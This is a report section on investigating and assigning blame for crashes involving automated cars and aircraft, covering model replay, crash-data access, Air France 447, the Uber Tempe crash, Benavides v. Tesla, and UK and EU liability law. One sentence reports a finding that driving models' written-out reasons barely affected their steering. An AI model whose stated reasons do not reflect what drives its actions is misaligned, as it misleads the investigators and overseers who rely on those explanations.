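Even a complete record may not explain the action of a learned model. Its action *a* can be written as

*a* = *f*(*x*, *m*, *w*)

A model's action depends on its current sensor input, what it has retained from earlier moments, and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. An investigator who reproduces all three should get the same action, apart from small differences caused by how the computer carries out the arithmetic.

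If the model steers toward the barrier again in the replay, the fault probably wasn't in the steering motor. But the replay reproduces the action without explaining it. When VNAV raised the nose at Melbourne, an engineer could point to the rule that made it do so. A learned model may have millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "level off until the path is reached".

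Investigators can learn more by changing one input at a time. In the Mountain View crash, Tesla's engineers suspected either a lost lane line or a stronger one on the left. An investigator could erase the left line from the recorded images and replay the approach, then restore that line, repaint the worn line on the right and replay it again. If only the first change kept the car in its lane, the stronger line would be the better explanation. If either change alone did, the error required both conditions, and naming one as the cause would be misleading. Neither result would show how the model would behave at a different exit.

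A model that writes out its reasons would leave investigators an explanation in the log. They should be wary of that explanation, because Manalu and colleagues found that changing such reasons had little effect on where the models they tested steered.

Replay needs full images, so Ford's thumbnails would not be enough. A hypothetical car with eight cameras, each producing 30 images a second at 1280 by 960 pixels and one byte per pixel, would generate about 295 megabytes a second. Thirty seconds of images would take up 8.8 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Limited storage is therefore a weak reason for not saving the images, although the memory has to survive the crash.

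Replay also requires the software version that was running at the time, and an update can remove it from every car on the road. Investigators sometimes test a similar car instead. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, the NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the site to find out which Autopilot functions a driver could turn on there. Such a test is good evidence only if the software behaves the same way in both cars. That was easier to establish for the two Fords, which still had the version of BlueCruise installed at the factory.

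A manufacturer can preserve evidence without delaying a safety update by keeping a copy of each old software version, along with its maps and settings. Aviation already keeps old versions usable, as the Airbus repairs after the JetBlue incident showed. The car would also have to log which version it was running, an item missing from the NTSB's minimum list.

### Who holds the data

Police read the airbag modules from both Fords themselves, but they needed Ford's help with the other modules. The NTSB says that without this help, investigators could not even have determined whether BlueCruise was on. A manufacturer may therefore have to find and decode the evidence against its own product. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the court that it did not have a crash snapshot that was on its servers. The judge attributed this to negligence, not bad faith.

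Drivers have less access to automation data than pilots or ground operators. After the crash in Katy, a Tesla executive published the driver's pedal data more than three weeks before the NTSB did. The data were accurate, but a company that holds the full log can choose which parts to publish, and the driver can't easily check what it left out. Storing automation data in the event data recorder, as the NTSB recommends, would probably let police read them as they now read the airbag module. The evidence would also no longer depend on a wireless connection or on the owner's revocable consent to share data with Ford.

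Pilots are more worried about who else might use the data. ECA and IFALPA want data captured from crews at work to be banned from criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals. They are especially cautious about eye tracking and heart rate monitoring. They point out that pilots consent to routine flight data monitoring on the understanding that it is used only for safety. If prosecutors could use the data, pilots would have good reason to oppose recordings that help prevent accidents.

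The associations also want investigators to be able to "reliably reconstruct what was shown" to an operator, without bias from the learning model. In practice, this means saving what was displayed, because the model might produce different advice if it were run again later. This demand partly conflicts with the ban, since a more complete record of what a pilot saw and did is also more useful to a prosecutor.

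A total ban would go too far if it kept out the best evidence that a pilot had been reckless. Restricting the use of routine monitoring data is easier to defend, because most of it comes from flights where nothing went wrong. Drivers have no comparable agreement. In Katy, the sheriff's office obtained the driver's written consent to search his car and phone, and the phone searches appeared in the criminal complaint. If the car's log had shown that nobody touched the accelerator, it would have been the strongest evidence in his defense.

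## Who is held responsible

A complete log can show what the machine and the operator each did, but courts, juries and lawmakers decide who should be held responsible for the result. They have reached very different conclusions about operators who did not understand what their machines were doing, sometimes about the same accident.

### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to explain how the people closest to a machine get blamed. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

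In her account, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Without a valid airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", which lacks the usual protection against stalling. One of the two junior pilots pulled the stick back. The aircraft climbed and slowed, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. The pilot kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

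The stall warning then misled the crew. Once the angle of attack became extreme, reaching about 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it made the reading valid again and restarted the warning, which stopped if the pilot raised the nose again. Neither pilot could feel the other's stick movements. Shortly before impact, one of them said "we don't understand anything".

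Elish argues that certification helped put the blame on the crew. The autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots the specified time to take over. It had disconnected as designed, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. A CNN story she considers typical didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes.

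The case does not fit Elish's concept neatly. She writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. They no longer understood the situation, but the controls still worked. Her evidence about blame is also a handful of news stories, not a count of the coverage.

Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for an automated system's failure, to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicized accident. She doesn't claim that operators are always blamed. The Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard of the overdoses, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

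### The Paris judgment

French courts took 17 years to decide whether anyone had committed a crime in the crash of flight 447. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found the companies negligent and civilly liable, but found no certain causal link between their negligence and the crash.

Airbus had named pilot error as the main cause. DW's *France* reports that a former test pilot representing Air France told the court the crew's reaction "remains a mystery in most respects". This is a weak argument against the pilots, because it is hard to fault them for failing to explain the aircraft's behavior in about four minutes if the airline could not explain their actions after 13 years.

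On May 21, 2026, the Paris court of appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court's summary of its findings, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), attributes four faults to Airbus. One is that, in the first seconds, the cockpit display showed no general message explaining where the failure came from. The court held that such a message would have let the crew react properly, and that Airbus should have added it after the first incidents involving all three probes.

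The other three faults concern what Airbus did before the flight. It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure, it had classed the probe failure as "major" instead of "hazardous", and it had been slow to warn airlines. The court faulted Air France for poor training and for not acting on its crews' reports of frozen probes.

The lack of an explanation during operation therefore became part of a criminal conviction. Airbus could probably have provided that explanation. The A330's computers had disconnected the autopilot because they had rejected the airspeed data, so they could have displayed a message such as "airspeed unreliable" without detecting anything more. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX, by contrast, had not detected that its sensor was wrong.

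It is less certain that the message would have saved the flight. It would have explained why the autopilot had disconnected, but it would not have alerted the crew to the stall a minute later, and they failed to act on a correct stall warning. The court did not need to show that the message alone would have been enough. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, a second article on the ruling, explains that under French case law any fault that contributes to a death can support a conviction, even if it wasn't the only cause.

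The judges traced the pilots' confusion to a lack of information about icing. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the crew had done all they could and nothing could be held against them. Her conclusion follows from the court's reasoning that the companies had left the crew unprepared, though it is generous to the pilot who held the nose up and goes further than Elish does.

The fine was €225,000 for each company, the legal maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). That is less than €1,000 per death, so the conviction matters mainly for the companies' reputations. The French airline pilots' union welcomed the conviction (SNPL, *Crash du vol AF447*, 2026).

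Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, which reviews questions of law and does not appear to have ruled yet. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 decision to drop the case, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. The point about the prosecutors holds only for the earlier stages. Zougmore reports in *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) that at the 2025 appeal hearing they asked for both companies to be convicted despite the pilots' errors.

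### Can there be nobody to blame?

Elish is concerned that the wrong person gets blamed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for the actions of machines that learn.

Matthias argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives based on them. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do and tell the operator, who takes over the responsibility by using it as instructed. A learning machine, however, develops its behavior from experience, in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict, so neither has enough control to be justly blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

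Someone can still be responsible for an automated action that nobody could predict. A company that sells a car without knowing how it will respond to an overturned truck is aware of that uncertainty. It can test more, restrict where the car drives or keep it off the market. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices about who must answer, not on how complex the technology is. Engineers and companies decide to build and release these systems, and society can insist that they answer for the results.

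In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps. The table below lists them, with driving examples added for this report.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed or punished | An attentive driver had no time to react, and no engineer foresaw the error |
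| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | The driver can tell the victim's family only that the car turned |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain decisions to the public | A regulator approved software that its staff could not interpret |
| Active responsibility | People who know and fulfill their duty to prevent harm | The engineers rely on the driver to catch errors, and the driver relies on the car |

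Johnson's reply works well for the first gap, because a company can be made to pay or change its product even if no single employee was at fault. It works less well for the second, because a manufacturer could compensate a family in full and still be unable to tell them why the car turned, especially if the path came from a learned model.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design for "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

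A stop button by itself satisfies neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise did not respond to a stopped car, which a driver has an obvious reason to avoid, so tracking failed. Tracing leads to Ford's engineers, who knew about the speed threshold, rather than to an owner whose manual left it out. The conditions help locate a problem like this, but they don't specify how responsive a system must be, or how much a person must understand, before the control counts as meaningful.

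### How people divide the blame

In many cases, a jury assigns the fault. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people do this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a primary driver was driving and a secondary driver could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

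In some versions, the primary driver was about to do the right thing and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine. In other versions, the primary driver made an error and the secondary driver failed to correct it. Both were at fault, but participants blamed the machine less than the human. In most of the crashes with partial automation, both the car and the driver missed a hazard, as in the second set of versions.

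Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that national safety rules might be needed instead of standards set case by case in court.

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied how people assign blame after a machine hands control to a person. One set of experiments involved a crash in a partly automated car, and the other involved a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. People eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the human who received control, and less on the machine, its developers or the company, even when the handover left that person almost no chance of succeeding. Avery calls this "fumble bias".

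To say that people blame someone too much, we need a standard for how much blame is right. Avery's best evidence is that participants split the fault equally when one human handed control to another, so the handover alone doesn't explain the extra blame a person gets when the other party is a machine. Participants also assigned more fault to actors they saw as having more moral capacity, which suggests that the person gets extra blame because the machine seems unable to deserve any.

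The bias also appeared whichever term Avery used, including "blame", "legal liability" and "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. That matters because jurors are supposed to decide causation separately from moral judgment. Teaching participants how difficult handovers are seemed to partly correct the bias. Real jurors hear from experts for days or weeks, so they may be less biased than people reading a short description.

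### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response for one second, a feature Uber had added to prevent needless braking. An alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, enough time for the car to travel less than four meters at about 40 mph.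 Elish adds that running Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would otherwise have been expected to stop the car.

Vasquez was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it named included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency.

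Within days, according to Elish, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

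Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could not have explained why the software failed to classify Herzberg consistently, but she only had to see a person in the road, so her conviction is defensible. The decision to charge nobody else is harder to defend, since Uber had designed the one-second delay and knew that its drivers worked alone for hours with little to do. If Arizona had used the Paris court's reasoning, Uber's contributing faults could have supported convicting the company without excusing Vasquez.

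### Benavides v. Tesla

A year after the Tempe crash, on April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

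The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which largely allowed the case to go to trial, sets out many undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. Pressing the accelerator overrode part of the system, while the car continued to steer itself. The two sides disagreed about whether it also disabled automatic braking.

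While McGee was reaching for his phone, his car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. In the fatal crashes at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, by contrast, the Teslas had not recognized the hazard.

McGee received two visual messages. One appeared 66 seconds before the crash and warned that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. This was accurate but did not mention the intersection. The other appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off without giving a cause. The car was then traveling at 62 mph, about 46 meters from the Tahoe. If McGee had braked hard at that instant, with no reaction time, he would still have hit it at about 25 mph.

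McGee's understanding of the system is less clear. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop for signs. He also said he had believed it would stop for a parked car, and after the crash he thought the braking and warning systems had malfunctioned. Law360 reports that he told the jury he had been "potentially too comfortable" with the technology. Whether or not a defect existed, his explanation of the car's failure was a guess based on a wrong mental model.

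In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with more than a check for hands on the wheel, and made the car warn McGee or brake. They also said that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee's record supports the argument about monitoring. In three months he had set off 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn it on again. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs,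 thought that Tesla's 2023 recall update would probably have prevented the crash by suspending his use of Autopilot.

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding, looking down and keeping his foot on the accelerator. It pointed to its repeated warnings and said that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision. It also said that the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted.

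Tesla's argument about causation is fairly strong. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. But a driver whose car isn't steering itself has a good reason not to search the floor at 62 mph. Tesla's argument about comparable cars is weaker. General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had at least two of the three features, since it limited hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera.

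The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled since.

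The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they make no sense when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages are for a defendant's own conduct, and a company can act recklessly while causing a minority of the harm. Tesla's better argument is that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness equivalent to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in a suit over the Delray Beach crash, on a record that Tesla describes as materially identical.

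Tesla also asked for smaller damages if its liability stood. It argued, among other things, for capping the punitive award at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. If it won every reduction it sought, it would owe no more than $46 million.

Outside groups disagree about how the Tesla verdict will affect other companies. Business groups warn that it could stifle innovation, according to Kang (2026) in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley (2026) in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Each prediction serves the interests of the group making it, and a single verdict that is still on appeal is not enough evidence to judge either one.

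The verdict also doesn't show that juries generally hold Tesla responsible, since the jury in an earlier trial over a fatal crash cleared the company (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had argued in that case that the driver had been drinking and that nothing proved Autopilot was on. McGee's 67% share of the blame is consistent with the blame experiments, but it's poor evidence of bias because he was speeding and looking at the floor.

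### Statutes that assign responsibility in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle some questions of responsibility before a crash happens. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer to the regulator for how the car behaves. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

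If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity lasts only until the end of a transition period, after which the user-in-charge is a driver again. The user-in-charge also keeps duties that don't depend on how the car drives, such as having insurance. An earlier law from 2018 requires the insurer to pay injured people first and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to prove what was wrong with the software to be compensated.

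All of this depends on whether anyone has to monitor the car. McGee, Vasquez and the two Ford drivers all had to monitor their cars, so the immunity would not have protected them. The Act helps people in their position indirectly, by making it an offense to market driver assistance in a way likely to confuse people into thinking the car drives itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

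The European Union has changed the rules for compensation instead. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. This avoids much of Matthias's problem, since a victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the machine's action.

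The injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, which is difficult when the manufacturer holds the data. The directive addresses this in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
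- **Presumptions.** The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defense. If a learned model has an error that no known test would reveal, this defense could reopen part of the gap in liability.

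Under the directive, the fault of a third party, such as a driver, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. In the Benavides case, Tesla would therefore have owed the victims all of their compensation instead of 33%, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. It would not have owed punitive damages under the directive, and European courts would probably have valued the losses at far less than $129 million.

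Legislators can also protect manufacturers. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### When the operator cannot say why

Suppose a car with partial automation swerves and hits a cyclist, and its driver cannot explain why. How the missing explanation affects the driver's responsibility depends heavily on whether the driver was watching the road. The table applies each approach to the driver's responsibility. The legal entries are predictions, since no court has decided these exact facts.

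| Approach | Driver was watching but had no time to react | Driver was looking at a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias's responsibility gap | Excuses | No excuse for failing to watch |
| Meaningful human control | Excuses if the driver could not have understood the system's limits | Excuses in part if the designers expected too much of the driver |
| Paris court's reasoning | Excuses if a lack of information caused the confusion | Probably no excuse, but the company may be guilty too |
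| Arizona criminal law, as in Tempe | Largely irrelevant, because the driver was not reckless | Irrelevant |
| Florida negligence law | Supports a smaller share of fault, or none | Irrelevant unless the company misled the driver |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No immunity, because the driver had to monitor the car | No immunity |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Irrelevant to the driver's fault, but opaque software can ease the victim's claim against the maker | The same |

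None of these approaches treats the inability to explain as an offense in itself. It can still count against a driver who knew that the car behaved unpredictably and relied on it anyway. The Mountain View driver could not have explained why his Tesla steered toward the barrier, but he knew that it did. If he had survived and killed someone else, prosecutors could have used his texts to show that he knew the risk.

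Pilots are less able than drivers to excuse themselves by saying they didn't understand an automated action, because 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command responsible whether or not the pilot understood what the aircraft did. But the rule doesn't require a court to find the pilot negligent, and it doesn't protect a manufacturer from liability. In the Air France Flight 447 case, a Paris court treated the crew's confusion as evidence against Airbus and Air France.

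A company's failure to explain can count against it in two ways. In Paris, the failure was a fault because Airbus could have told the crew more. Under the EU directive, it can help the victim even if the manufacturer also doesn't know why the car swerved, because the technical complexity that prevents an explanation can also lower the standard of proof. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to build systems whose actions they can reconstruct.

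A driver who was watching the road still has to convince people of that. Jurors who share the bias Avery found may assume that an attentive driver would have reacted, and the driver's account will be hard to tell from an excuse. The EU directive's disclosure rules apply to claims for compensation, so they won't necessarily help someone facing a criminal charge. That driver would have to obtain the car's data through criminal procedure, which would work only if the manufacturer had saved it.
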